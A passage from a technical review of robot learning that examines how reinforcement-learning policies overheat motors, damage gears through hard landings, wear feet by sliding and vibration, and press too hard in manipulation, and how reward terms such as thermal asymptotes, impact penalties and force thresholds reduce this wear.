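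In the test on the real robot, it carried 3 kg on its back and walked at 1 m/s on flat ground. The baseline policy, trained without the temperature reward, stopped after about 7 minutes because the front-left knee motor overheated. The thermal policy walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out, with every motor below 60 °C. The tests took place outdoors and the motors did not start at the same temperatures, which could explain part of the difference but probably not a factor of almost four.

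A bigger problem for the comparison is that neither policy's reward penalized torque, so training put little pressure on the 7-minute baseline to use less of it. An ordinary squared-torque penalty might have closed much of the gap. This is plausible because, in the researchers' simulations, the thermal policy held the body higher and at a steeper pitch, so the same joint torque produced more upward force. Peak and RMS torques both fell while the vertical forces on the ground stayed about the same. A torque penalty would also favor such a posture.

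The policy kept this cautious posture even when its motors were cool, and Qian and colleagues say the posture limits the robot on steep slopes and stairs. Ségas and colleagues point out that the heating rate is an imperfect signal because it depends on the motor's starting temperature as well as the gait. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly but barely heats one that is already near its steady temperature.

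### A second policy that steps in when motors get hot

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, from the same laboratory as the previous method, splits the job between two networks. The researchers first trained a policy to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles without any temperature term. They then froze it and trained a second network, the *residual policy*, which receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each target angle:

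$$q_{\text{target}} = q_0 + a_{\text{walk}} + a_{\text{correction}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the joint's default angle. The thermal reward multiplies each motor's heating rate by a weight that, according to the paper, is close to zero when the motor is cool and grows exponentially above about 50 °C. Another term penalizes large corrections. Together, these terms encourage the residual policy to make little or no correction when the robot is cool and larger corrections as it warms up.

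The researchers took an A1 with a 3 kg payload along a 650 m outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The original walking policy overheated a knee motor after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along the route. With the residual policy, the robot finished in about 13 minutes without any motor reaching 50 °C, and it could presumably have kept walking. As in the earlier A1 work, the original policy's reward had no torque term.

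They also tested a single policy that combined walking and thermal protection. It walked with a high posture even when the motors were cool, and it fell on the way down the stairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the policy's thermal training took place on nearly flat ground. The researchers chose that ground because the policy stopped following commands and stood still when they tried the thermal training on difficult terrain.

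In simulated tests on stairs and slopes, the residual policy performed almost as well as the original walking policy when the motors started at 30 °C. When they started at 58 °C, just below the limit, the original policy overheated them in about 70% of trials and the residual policy in fewer than 10%. But the residual policy also drifted off course in about 70% of the trials on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. It let the robot turn away from the climb, which kept the motors from warming further but may not be possible on a narrow staircase.

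### Predicting the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues use a reward based on each motor's thermal asymptote, the temperature it would eventually reach if the current gait continued, instead of its actual temperature, which changes slowly. A change in torque shifts the asymptote within a single gait cycle. Because the asymptote doesn't depend on how warm the robot already is, the policy needs no temperature input.

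The method depends on a good thermal model. The researchers used their 22-parameter model of the Go2. It includes 13 temperatures, one for each motor and one for the robot's body, which has no sensor of its own.

Temperature readings alone cannot determine the scale of the parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and cooling coefficient would leave the predicted temperatures unchanged. The researchers therefore also measured the electrical power drawn from the battery. A version fitted without these measurements estimated the robot's idle power at 18 W, when the true figure was 44 W. The full model had an average error of 0.97 °C on twelve test runs set aside until the end, and a slightly lower error on the hottest motor.

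To find the asymptotes, they set the rate of temperature change to zero, so that heat enters each motor as fast as it leaves. In simplified form, the balance for motor $i$ is:

$$k\,\overline{\tau_i^2}\,\big(1+\alpha\,(T_i-25)\big) + f\,\overline{|\dot q_i|} + p \;=\; g_i(v)\,(T_i - T_{\text{air}}) + \sum_j g_{ij}\,(T_i - T_j)$$

The left side is the heat from the windings, friction and the motor's electronics. The factor with $\alpha$ accounts for the rise in copper's resistance as it warms. The right side is the heat lost to the air, which increases with walking speed $v$, plus the heat passed to neighboring motors and the body. The bars mark averages over the gait.

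This equation is linear in the temperatures, so the 12 motor equations and a similar one for the body form a linear system with 13 unknowns. A computer solves it in microseconds, fast enough to run for every simulated robot at every step. Heat capacity does not appear in the system because it affects only how quickly the motors reach their final temperatures.

During training, the averages cover about one second, and the air temperature is fixed at 30 °C. The cooling term uses the commanded walking speed instead of the actual speed. Otherwise, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than instructed, since the extra airflow would count as cooling.

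### Turning twelve temperatures into one penalty

The reward has to focus on the hottest motors without ignoring the ones just behind them. Ségas and colleagues first rescale each asymptote so that 40 °C or less becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1. They then combine the twelve values $x_i$ with a power mean:

$$r_{\text{heat}} = -0.2\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p = 20$$

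The power mean is an ordinary average when $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Suppose one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 60 °C, so that $x$ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the rest. The power mean is 0.88. If the policy lowers the hot motor's asymptote by 4 degrees, the power mean falls to 0.79. If it lowers a cooler motor's asymptote by the same amount, the power mean stays at 0.88 to several decimal places. An ordinary average would fall by the same small amount in both cases.

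Penalizing only the highest motor temperature would not reward the policy for relieving the second-hottest motor. If training instead penalized the variance in temperature between motors, the policy could reduce the penalty by heating the cool ones.

In the two-joint example, minimizing the power mean of the squared torques with $p = 20$ gives torques of 3.35 and 3.29, almost the equal split that is best for the hottest joint.

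### How much better than a torque penalty?

The baseline was a version of *DreamWaQ* (2023), a method for walking over difficult terrain with limited sensors. Its reward already penalized joint power and the variance of power across joints, both rough proxies for heat. Neither accounts for the heat a motor produces while holding a bent knee still, and the baseline walked in a crouch.

For the thermal policy, the researchers replaced these two terms with the new reward and dropped a term for body height. They switched on the thermal reward only after 5,000 training iterations, once the policy could handle the terrain.

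They also trained a stronger baseline with the heaviest squared-torque penalty that still let policies learn to walk on every terrain. The table shows the highest predicted asymptotic temperature for a simulated Go2 carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s in 30 °C air. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with five saved policies from each.

| Policy | Hottest asymptote |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
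| Baseline with squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| Thermal reward, weight −0.2 | 72 °C |
| Thermal reward, weight −0.3 | 67 °C |

The ordinary torque penalty lowered the predicted temperature by 51 degrees from the baseline, compared with 59 degrees for the chosen thermal policy (weight −0.2). This brought the prediction below the Go2's 86 °C cut-off, and a thermal reward at half the chosen weight did no better. Part of the remaining 8-degree difference may come from the missing body-height term, since supporting the robot on straighter legs takes less torque at the knee. The thermal model therefore has an advantage over a strong torque penalty, but a much smaller one than the headline result suggests.

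The extra margin could still matter. With 5 kg, the thermal policy's predicted steady temperature was 4.6 °C higher when based on the gait measured on the real robot than in simulation. If the torque-penalty policy had the same gap, its hottest motor would settle at about 85 °C in a 30 °C room, very close to shutting down. This is a guess, because Ségas and colleagues report no endurance run for that policy on the real robot.

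The thermal reward made the robot slightly worse at following commands on stairs, where its velocity error was 18–19% higher than the baseline's. That is a difference of only 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded 0.8 m/s. The torque-penalty policy's error rose by a similar amount, so the increase probably comes from using less torque in general. On uphill slopes, the thermal policy ended up 20% closer to its intended position than the baseline. Raising the reward's weight to −0.3 increased the velocity error on more types of terrain for only a few degrees of extra margin, so the researchers chose −0.2.

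### 19 minutes against 174

Ségas and colleagues compared the thermal policy with the original baseline on real Go2 hardware. Each robot walked at 1 m/s on a flat indoor floor with 5 kg on its back. The robot running the baseline overheated and shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The robot running the thermal policy walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until its battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 degrees below the cut-off.

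They also ran both policies without a payload on a factory circuit with a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. The baseline overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps. The thermal policy completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

The room was cooler for the baseline, which favored it. On the flat floor, the temperature was 22 °C for the baseline and 26 °C for the thermal policy, and on the circuit it was 23 °C and 25 °C. Equal conditions would therefore probably have widened the gap. A more serious weakness is that each policy ran only once in each comparison. A ninefold difference is unlikely to be chance, but single runs cannot show how much endurance varies between robots or between policies from different training runs.

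With the 5 kg payload, the Go2's thermal policy protected the hottest motor and also drew less power than the baseline (142 W versus 244 W). In the two-joint example and on the Go2-W, by contrast, relieving the hottest joint increased the total squared torque. The results probably differ because the Go2 baseline was wasteful. Standing up from a crouch reduces the torque at the knees without adding much elsewhere, so it lowers both the total and the peak. Relieving the hottest joint increases total energy use only when a gait is already close to the least total torque for its load.

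### One model for each type of robot

The walking results that used a thermal model in training come from two types of small robot dog, the A1 and the Go2. The Go2 model worked on a second Go2 without refitting, which suggests that one model can serve every robot of a type. A different type needs its own model. The Go2 model required more than eight hours of recorded runs, with battery power and air temperature logged throughout, and the A1 model came from separate experiments on the A1.

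Hardware changes can also make a model out of date. The racing G1's cooling plates would change how its motors lose heat, as would a costume like Olaf's. Of the humanoids in this section, the racing G1 had no temperature in its reward, and the bar-swinging robot had only the fast running total.

The asymptote is also limited, because it applies only if the current gait continues indefinitely. With one-second averages, climbing stairs for a few seconds incurs the same penalty per second as climbing them endlessly, although the motors barely warm up in a few seconds. This may explain some of the lost accuracy on stairs.

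A policy without a temperature input also walks the same way whether its motors are at 30 or 80 °C. It cannot use extra torque while the robot is cool or move more cautiously when the robot is hot, as Olaf's policy and the A1's residual policy can. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate controller that would adjust the robot's commanded speed based on the model's temperature predictions.

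## Why do hard landings, sliding feet and vibration escape torque and speed limits?

A foot that hits the ground too hard can damage a gear within milliseconds, whereas motor heat takes minutes to build up. Much of the load in a hard landing comes from the robot's own momentum, so a limit on motor torque does little to prevent the damage. A foot can also slide, and a joint can shake, while torque and speed stay well within their limits.

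### A landing ends before the policy can react

To stop a moving foot, the ground has to take away its momentum. The average force is the momentum divided by the stopping time:

$$F = \frac{m\,v}{\Delta t}$$

When a 0.5 kg foot lands at 1 m/s and stops in 2 milliseconds, the average force on it is 250 N. If the sole, leg and ground give enough to lengthen the stop to 10 milliseconds, the average drops to 50 N. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is about 1.6 times the average, or roughly 390 N for the 2-millisecond stop.

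A policy that runs 50 times a second acts every 20 milliseconds, so a hard landing can begin and end between two commands. The policy can only prepare for the impact, by slowing the foot, bending the leg or softening the joints before contact.

Joint speed limits do little to prevent hard landings. A knee that turns at a modest 5 radians per second moves the end of a 20 cm lower leg at 1 m/s. If the robot drops with its legs held still, its joint speeds are zero, but its feet still hit the ground at the speed of the fall.

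Simulators also represent impact forces poorly. With physics steps of 5 milliseconds, as in Rudin and colleagues' training, a 0.5 kg foot that lands at 1 m/s and stops within one step experiences an average force of 100 N, even if the real contact would last 2 milliseconds and average 250 N. The simulator for *HOPPY* (2020), a hopping robot kit for teaching, treats a landing as instantaneous, so it gives the total momentum that the ground absorbs but no realistic peak force. A penalty on simulated contact force therefore depends partly on the time step and on how soft the simulated ground is.

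### Why gears make impacts worse

Most robot joints use gears to trade a motor's speed for torque. With a gear ratio of $N$, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns $N$ times for each turn of the joint. When an impact changes the joint's speed, the gear teeth must change the rotor's speed by $N$ times as much. At the joint, the rotor therefore resists the change as if its inertia were $N^2$ times larger, and this larger value is called the *reflected inertia*.

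Figures in *Reacting to Contact* (2022), a paper on motors for robots that touch their surroundings, show how strong this effect is. One motor has a rotor 5 mm across and 88:1 gearing, and the other has a 41 mm rotor and no gears. The larger rotor has about 1,300 times the inertia of the smaller one, but after gearing, the small motor has six times as much inertia at its output as the large motor.

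Wensing, Wang and colleagues, in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, worked out what this means for a landing leg. Their model has a body, a leg, a motor between them and a stiff spring under the foot. They set the motor's torque to zero to isolate the impact. Leaving out a small term for gravity, the peak force is:

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx v\sqrt{k\,m_e},\qquad m_e = m_{\text{leg}} + \frac{m_{\text{body}}\,I}{m_{\text{body}}\,r^2 + I}$$

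Here $v$ is the landing speed, $k$ is the stiffness of the sole and ground, $I$ is the reflected inertia, and $r$ is the lever arm between the motor and the foot. The effective mass $m_e$ is the mass the ground has to stop at first. It ranges from the mass of the leg alone, if the rotor has no inertia and the joint gives way freely, to the mass of the whole body, if the reflected inertia is so large that the joint behaves as if it were locked.

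The table applies the formula to a landing at 1 m/s. The other inputs are a 32 kg body, a 3 kg leg and a thin rubber sole on rigid ground, which roughly match the MIT Cheetah, a four-legged running robot.

| Reflected inertia | Effective mass | Peak force | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 kg | 1,730 N | 2.7 ms |
| 0.01 kg·m² (similar to the Cheetah) | 4.0 kg | 1,990 N | 3.1 ms |
| 0.09 kg·m² (triple the gear ratio) | 10.0 kg | 3,170 N | 5.0 ms |

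In the middle row, the force is nearly six times the robot's weight even though the motor produces no torque, so nothing unusual would appear in a log of motor torque.

A higher gear ratio reduces the motor heating discussed in the previous sections but makes impacts harsher. If friction is ignored, tripling the ratio cuts the torque the motor needs to a third and the heat in its windings to a ninth, but it also multiplies the reflected inertia by nine. Wensing and colleagues warn that too high a ratio can break a leg on contact. *HOPPY* uses minimal gearing for this reason, and *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026), on humanoid leg design, also links a lower effective mass at the foot to gentler impacts.

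### Broken knee gears in robot soccer

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported the best-known case of impact damage under a learned policy in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained humanoid robots, 51 cm tall and weighing 3.5 kg, to play one-on-one soccer. Under the learned policy, the robots walked almost three times as fast as under the scripted controller and, with a run-up, kicked the ball a third harder.

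Training limited each joint's target angle and capped the simulated motors at 4.1 N·m. The policies still developed highly dynamic gaits and kicks, and the shock of feet hitting the ground or the ball often broke knee gears.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen within the cap. The researchers' fitted motor model has a reflected inertia of 0.045 kg·m². If an impact changes the knee's speed by 1 radian per second in 5 milliseconds, the gears have to carry about 9 N·m to change the rotor's speed with it, which is more than twice the motor's maximum torque.

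To reduce the load, the researchers penalized it directly. The MuJoCo simulator computes *constraint forces*, which include the forces that keep a foot from passing through the floor. They took the torque these forces produce at the knee and penalized peaks above 5 N·m, added up over time. The simulated motor can't produce that much torque, so a penalty on motor torque could not have picked out these peaks.

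Haarnoja and colleagues report that the policies rarely broke knee gears with this penalty and a second reward for staying upright. They give no breakage counts in the main paper, and other changes, such as the rubber tiles on the pitch, may have helped. They also don't report torques from the real robots, whose motors regulate voltage instead of torque, so the 4.1 N·m cap is known to hold only in simulation. The penalty is still a likely reason for the improvement because it targets the suspected cause.

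Other joints continued to wear. The robots' performance declined quickly with use, mainly because the hip joints loosened or the joint-angle sensors lost their calibration, and the team had to service the robots regularly. The team had already modified the hips to spread sideways loads and reduce fatigue.

### Penalizing contact force

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti, 2021) describes a similar problem with Solo8, a light four-legged robot trained to hop and bound in two stages. In the first stage, the policy earned reward for copying a computed example of the motion, including its joint speeds, and for choosing target angles that the joints could reach. The reward had no term for torque or contact force.

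The first-stage policies worked in simulation, but on the real robot some stood still, some shook, and others landed with severe impacts. The researchers point out that a policy can benefit from hard impacts in simulation by exploiting flaws in the contact model.

In the second stage, they replaced the copying reward with a direct reward for the task and penalized contact force:

$$r_{\text{contact}} = \begin{cases} -k\sum_i F_i & \text{if } \sum_i F_i > F_{\text{limit}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

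The sum runs over the four feet. Supporting the body's weight adds no penalty if the threshold is high enough, while a hard landing adds a penalty proportional to the total force. The second stage also penalized sudden changes in torque and varied the ground height by up to 5 cm in either direction, so the policy couldn't rely on landing at an exact moment.

The researchers then started the real robot from heights of up to 1 m. The landing forces barely exceeded those of its regular 50 cm hops, and it returned to its normal rhythm after two hops. Solo8 has no force sensors in its feet, so the researchers estimated these forces from the motor torques. They note that the estimate ignores energy absorbed by the structure and the drive system. It also misses much of the initial impact, because the inertia of the leg and rotors carries the load before the motors respond. The estimate is therefore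 weak evidence about the peak force, though it is good evidence that the landing was gentle after the first few milliseconds.

Falls are the extreme case. In *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators*, Ma, Farshidian and Hutter (2023) trained a policy to protect ALMA, a 58 kg four-legged robot with an arm. They name high stress on the drives during impacts as a common cause of damage in heavy robots. Their reward penalized torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, collisions and sudden changes in the body's motion.

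In 2,560 simulated falls, the learned falling policy reduced the shock to the body compared with two emergency controllers, one that locks the joints and one that lets them move against resistance. The peak force inside the joints was much lower than with locked joints, but only marginally lower than with joints that could move. Letting the joints yield therefore gave the gears most of the protection that the learned policy did.

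### Rewards for softer footsteps

More recent work often approaches impacts through noise, because robots for homes and theme parks have to be quiet. The developers of *Olaf*, the Disney character with the overheating neck, also wanted to get rid of its loud footsteps. They added a penalty on how much each foot's vertical velocity changes from one simulation step to the next:

$$r_{\text{impact}} = -\sum_{\text{feet}} \min\!\big(\Delta v_z^2,\ \Delta v_{\max}^2\big)$$

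Since force is mass times change in velocity per unit of time, penalizing the squared change in the foot's velocity at each time step roughly penalizes the square of the force that stops the foot. With time steps of 2 milliseconds, a foot that goes from 1 m/s to rest in one step adds 1 to the sum before any cap. If it slows evenly over five steps, it adds five times 0.04, or 0.2. The developers capped the term because the physics engine sometimes produces huge velocity changes at contact, which can destabilize training, but this also means that beyond a certain point, a harder landing adds no further penalty.

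On the real robot, the new term lowered the average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run, and Olaf's gait stayed close to the animators' design. Without the term, the feet moved faster at landing. The rest of the reward already penalized joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt commands, so those penalties were not enough to produce soft landings at the weights used. The developers expect less wear and a longer working life but measured neither, and they don't report whether the leg torques stayed within a limit.

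In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) did similar work on aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose owners complained about its loud steps. The researchers penalized foot speed at contact in every direction, including vertically. The policy could also adjust each joint's stiffness and detect contact through switches in the feet, so it could keep a joint soft for landing and then stiffen it to carry weight.

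In simulation, the average foot speed at contact was 0.123 m/s, down from 0.417 m/s for a baseline trained on standard walking rewards. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so at these average speeds the foot lands with less than a tenth of the energy. The real robot was also quieter than under Sony's own controllers, including one designed for quiet walking.

The quietest policy coped worst with slopes, while the loud baseline climbed the steepest one tested, at 7 degrees. Quiet walking was also hard to train. When Watanabe and colleagues applied the full penalties from the start, training either failed to converge or taught the robot to avoid noise by standing still. They had to let it learn to walk first and then increase the penalty on foot speed fivefold.

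### QuietWalk: estimating force without a foot sensor

Foot speed is only an indirect measure of force. In *QuietWalk*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to penalize the force itself on a Unitree G1, without requiring a force sensor on the robot running the finished policy.

They first walked a real G1 with pressure-sensing insoles under its feet. From these recordings, they trained a network to estimate the vertical force on each foot from the last 0.12 seconds of joint angles, speeds and accelerations. The network also has to obey the robot's equation of motion, which in simplified form is:

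$$J^{\top} f = M\ddot q + C + G - \tau$$

The right side adds the torques needed to accelerate the robot and hold it against gravity, then subtracts $\tau$, the torque that the motors and friction produce. The remainder must come from the ground forces $f$, which $J^{\top}$ converts into joint torques. On new recordings, the typical force error was about 14 N per foot. Without the equation of motion, it was 79 N for one foot and 106 N for the other.

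Hu and colleagues then froze this network and used it in simulation to penalize the sum of the squared forces on the two feet. A robot's average vertical force over many steps has to equal its weight, so the penalty can only discourage spikes and uneven loading. It also favors keeping both feet on the ground, because the sum is $W^2$ when one foot carries the whole weight $W$ and half that when both feet share it equally.

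In tests at 1.2 m/s on four types of floor, the barefoot G1 averaged 7.2 decibels quieter than with a standard learned policy, and its loudest moments were 5 decibels quieter. Unitree's own controller appears to have been about 4 decibels quieter still on average.

The force estimate can miss short spikes, which matter for gears, because the insoles and the network sample 50 times a second and a 5-millisecond spike can fall between two samples. The small error shows that the network follows the load on the foot through a step, but not that it captures the peak at landing. Hu and colleagues compared the policies by noise rather than measured ground force, so the reduction in force on the real robot is an inference. The reward included terms for joint energy and smooth motion, but the paper doesn't report whether joint torques stayed within a limit.

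### What noise reveals about force

A reduction of 13.5 decibels means that sound pressure fell to about a fifth, but landing force may not have fallen by the same amount. A microphone also picks up motors and gears, and a short, hard contact produces more of the high frequencies that people hear well.

The floor and the robot's footwear can affect the noise of a step more than the policy does. Hu and colleagues tested their quiet policy in sneakers, skate shoes and high heels. The noise differed by almost 20 decibels between high heels on wood and sneakers on a yoga mat, far more than it differed between policies. Some of that probably reflects a difference in force, since a soft sole makes the landing last longer. But a wooden floor also resonates, which makes a step louder without putting more load on the leg.

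Noise is therefore most useful for comparing two policies on the same robot, floor and footwear, at the same speed and with the same microphone. Olaf's result is such a comparison, and its feet moved faster without the impact term, which supports the conclusion that the term made its landings softer. Decibel figures from different robots are little help in judging which one lands harder.

The load on the gears depends on posture as well as foot force, so even an exact measurement of the force is not enough to determine it. A 250 N force that passes 5 cm from the knee's axis produces 12.5 N·m of torque there, but only 2.5 N·m if it passes 1 cm away. A straighter leg usually shortens this lever arm, but it also gives way less, which increases the force. Ma and colleagues advise against catching a heavy robot's fall with a fully stretched arm because of the stress on the drives. The upright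 gaits that keep motors cool may stress the drives in a similar way on landing.

### Sliding feet and the wear law

A foot slides when the horizontal force on it exceeds the vertical load times the coefficient of friction. This can take very little torque. For the standard Open Ant, a small four-legged research robot, Lupu and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.6 on their wooden floor. With two legs on the ground, each foot carries about 6 N and slides when the horizontal force reaches about 3.5 N. If the lower leg is at 45°, the knee torque when the foot starts to slide is between 0.3 and 1.1 N·m, depending on the direction of the push, while the knee motor can produce 4.1 N·m.

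A simple rule for how much material sliding removes, usually called Archard's law, is:

$$V = \kappa\,F\,s$$

Here $V$ is the volume worn away, $F$ is the load pressing the surfaces together, $s$ is the sliding distance and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the materials. A foot that slides 1 cm under 150 N wears 2.5 times as much as one that slides 3 cm under 20 N.

Common slip penalties leave out the load. The one in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on a training algorithm for legged robots, adds up the horizontal speed of every foot whose recent contact force exceeded 1 N:

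$$r_{\text{slide}} = w\sum_{\text{feet}} \lVert v_{xy}\rVert \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(\max F > 1\ \text{N}\big)$$

The last factor is 1 if the force exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, and the weight $w$ is negative. Added up over time, the penalty measures sliding distance. But a foot that brushes the floor with 2 N gets the same penalty as one that drags the same distance under 150 N. In the example above, the 3 cm slide would get three times the penalty of the 1 cm slide, although it causes less wear.

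Other slip penalties, including aibo's, use the square of the speed. Sliding 1 cm in a tenth of a second is then penalized ten times as much as sliding 1 cm in a full second, although both cause the same wear under the wear law. Squared speed may still be better for preventing falls, because a sudden slip is more dangerous than a slow one. For wear, a penalty based on force multiplied by sliding speed would match the law more closely, and a simulator already computes both.

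### Holes in the Open Ant's feet

The Open Ant learned on the real hardware within joint-angle and torque limits, but it still wore holes in its feet as it learned. The wooden floor also shed fine dust, which changed the friction as training went on.

The researchers fitted 3D-printed "socks" of flexible plastic, which also improved grip. They attribute the damage to the tips of the feet to repeated impacts, so sliding may not have been the main cause. They also found worn plastic gears in a motor of the type used in the cheaper version, although excess thread-locking glue had contaminated that motor.

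These observations show that a robot can damage itself while its motors cap the torque, but Lupu and colleagues don't report how much material the feet lost per hour or per meter, or what the torques were at the time. The observations also can't separate wear caused by the learned gait from wear caused by the learning process. One of the two algorithms began with about four minutes of random movement, and both kept trying out actions as they learned. A finished policy might wear the robot's feet more slowly, or faster if it walks harder.

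### Rapid shaking

A policy can also strain gears and motors by alternating its commands many times a second. Gears have a little play between their teeth, so each time the torque reverses, the teeth cross this gap and hit the other side. A policy that runs at 50 Hz and alternates its command at every step can cause 50 reversals a second, or 180,000 an hour.

Such shaking can stay within both torque and speed limits. If a knee on one of the soccer robots vibrates by 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) to either side, 20 times a second, its speed peaks at 0.63 radians per second. Accelerating the rotor back and forth takes up to about 3.6 N·m, just under the 4.1 N·m cap. The RMS torque is about 2.5 N·m, which heats the motor even though the knee barely moves.

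Haarnoja and colleagues reduced the risk with a filter that adds 20% of each new command to 80% of the previous filtered one. If the policy's commands alternate at every step, the filter shrinks the alternation to one ninth of its size. Many other training setups penalize the squared change between commands, which works well against large jumps but barely discourages small vibrations. Halving a vibration's size cuts the penalty to a quarter, but the torque can still reverse just as often.

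In early simulation experiments with the Open Ant, some policies earned high rewards by making the robot's feet jitter rapidly, because flaws in the simulated contact let the jittering push the robot forward. The simulated motors had torque limits chosen to match the hardware, but these didn't prevent the jittering. This way of moving didn't work on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues removed it by changing the softness and damping of the simulated contact, and they also made the simulated motors respond more slowly.

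In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) first trained policies for Cassie, a 31 kg two-legged robot, to imitate recorded walking motions. The robot's pelvis shook both in simulation and on the hardware. The shaking did not affect the task in simulation, but the researchers judged that it caused excessive wear on the real robot. They did not measure that wear or report joint torques.

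They retrained the policy with a reward for keeping the pelvis steady. When they simply continued training with the new reward and a commanded speed of zero, the robot lost the ability to step and stood still. They also trained the new policy to stay close to examples of the old one's behavior, and the robot stepped in place much more smoothly.

In a further round of training, Xie and colleagues rewarded only low joint accelerations, again keeping the policy close to its predecessor. Cassie's footsteps became noticeably softer and quieter, although the reward didn't include contact force. Olaf's baseline also penalized joint acceleration but still landed loudly, which may be because the penalty was one small term among more than twenty in its reward.

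## How do manipulation policies succeed at a task while pressing too hard?

A policy for a robot arm or hand usually earns its reward for the result, such as getting a peg to the bottom of its hole, whether it pressed with 6 N or 20 N. The contact force acts equally on the robot and the object, but they can withstand different amounts. Robot fingers can crush a raspberry without being damaged, but gripping a steel part for long enough can overheat the motors even if the grip doesn't mark the part.

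### A target inside the object

Most manipulation policies command positions rather than forces, through the same spring-like control as walking policies. If a rigid surface stops the hand short of the target, the hand comes to rest but keeps pressing with a steady force:

$$F = k\,d$$

Here $k$ is the controller's stiffness, or gain, and $d$ is the position error, the distance by which the target lies beyond the surface.

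Suppose a policy sets a target 2 cm below a tabletop. With a gain of 400 N/m, the hand presses with 8 N, and with 800 N/m it presses with 16 N. In both cases the command is the same and the hand is at rest in the same position, so limits on joint angle or speed cannot detect the difference. At a joint half a meter from the line of the force, the contact adds 4 N·m of torque in the first case and 8 N·m in the second. Both torques are small for a large arm, but if the contact accounts for most of the joint's torque, the motor heats four times as fast at the higher gain.

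An object that gives way reduces the force. If it behaves like a spring of stiffness $k_o$, the force becomes:

$$F = d\,\frac{k\,k_o}{k + k_o}$$

On a foam block with a stiffness of 400 N/m, the same target produces 4 N at the lower gain and 5.3 N at the higher one. At the higher gain, a policy trained on this foam would press three times as hard on a rigid object as on the foam if it sent the same commands.

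### A penalty that kept a robot hand from touching anything

A lower torque limit would cap the force, but some tasks need a high force briefly. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of hammering a nail and turning a lever. The limit has to allow that much force, so the robot can also use it at every other moment.

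They penalized impacts instead, which they defined as any increase in fingertip force $f$ from one step to the next:

$$m_t = \max(0,\ f_{t+1} - f_t), \qquad r_{\text{impact}} = -\sum_{\text{fingers}} \frac{m_t}{1 + e^{-2(m_t - 2)}}$$

The penalty is small when force increases by well below 2 N in one step, and close to the size of the increase above that. The policy received a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 N. Jumping from 0 to 5 N in one step brings a penalty of about 5, while five increases of 1 N each bring a total penalty of 0.6. At 20 steps a second, the gradual press takes only a fifth of a second longer.

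A gentle press therefore earns more than no press, but the simulated hand never learned to press gently. Early in training, it hit the block more or less at random and incurred the penalty before it ever earned the reward, so it learned to avoid contact entirely.

A common way to encourage exploration is to reward a policy for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Huang and colleagues first rewarded poor predictions of the hand's next state, but the hand mostly moved into unusual poses and made little contact. They then trained five small networks to predict the impact penalty and rewarded the policy when those predictions were wrong. This curiosity reward applied only on impact and shrank as the penalty grew. It encouraged light contact, and the policy learned the task as quickly as one trained without an impact penalty.

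In a harder version, the block "broke" if an impact exceeded 3 N, and the attempt ended with a reward of −0.5. Policies trained on the task reward alone now failed as well, because they learned from a few accidental breakages to leave the block alone. Combining the penalty with curiosity worked best in simulation and on a real Shadow Hand, a five-fingered hand driven by tendons.

Huang and colleagues were motivated partly by wear on the robot, but they measured only forces, at the fingertips and on the block. Their controller kept the target angles within each joint's range, but they don't report whether motor torques stayed within a limit. The penalty also ignores sustained force, so a hand incurs almost no penalty for slowly building up to a crushing grip or for holding that grip until its motors overheat.

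### FORGE: force, gain and success

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, penalized the level of force rather than its increase. They trained policies in simulation for a Franka Panda arm to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut, with an error of up to 5 mm in the estimated position of the fixed part. The arm therefore had to search by touch. The penalty is:

$$r_{\text{force}} = -\beta\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert F\rVert - F_{\text{th}}\big)$$

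Training varied the threshold $F_{\text{th}}$ between 5 and 10 N and the controller gain between 400 and 800 N/m. The policy received the threshold and a noisy force measurement but not the gain, so it could adapt to a stiff controller only by reacting to the force. A clip kept each target within 1.6 to 2.5 cm of the hand, which capped the commanded force at 6.4 to 20 N, depending on the settings. The reward had no term for joint torque or joint speed, and Noseworthy and colleagues don't report whether the joints stayed within their limits.

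The table gives results on the real arm, with 45 trials of each policy on each task. It lists the average force over a trial and the average peak force. IndustReal is an earlier training method that uses no force measurements.

| Policy | Peg: success | Peg: average / peak force | Gear: success | Gear: average / peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, gain 600 | 84% | 5.5 / 12.8 N | 98% | 8.0 / 15.1 N |
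| No force penalty, gain 600 | 71% | 10.7 / 16.6 N | 73% | 9.5 / 15.7 N |
| No force penalty, gain 400 | 64% | 6.9 / 11.9 N | 82% | 6.5 / 11.0 N |
| No force sensing | 82% | 7.1 / 14.2 N | 93% | 8.5 / 14.7 N |
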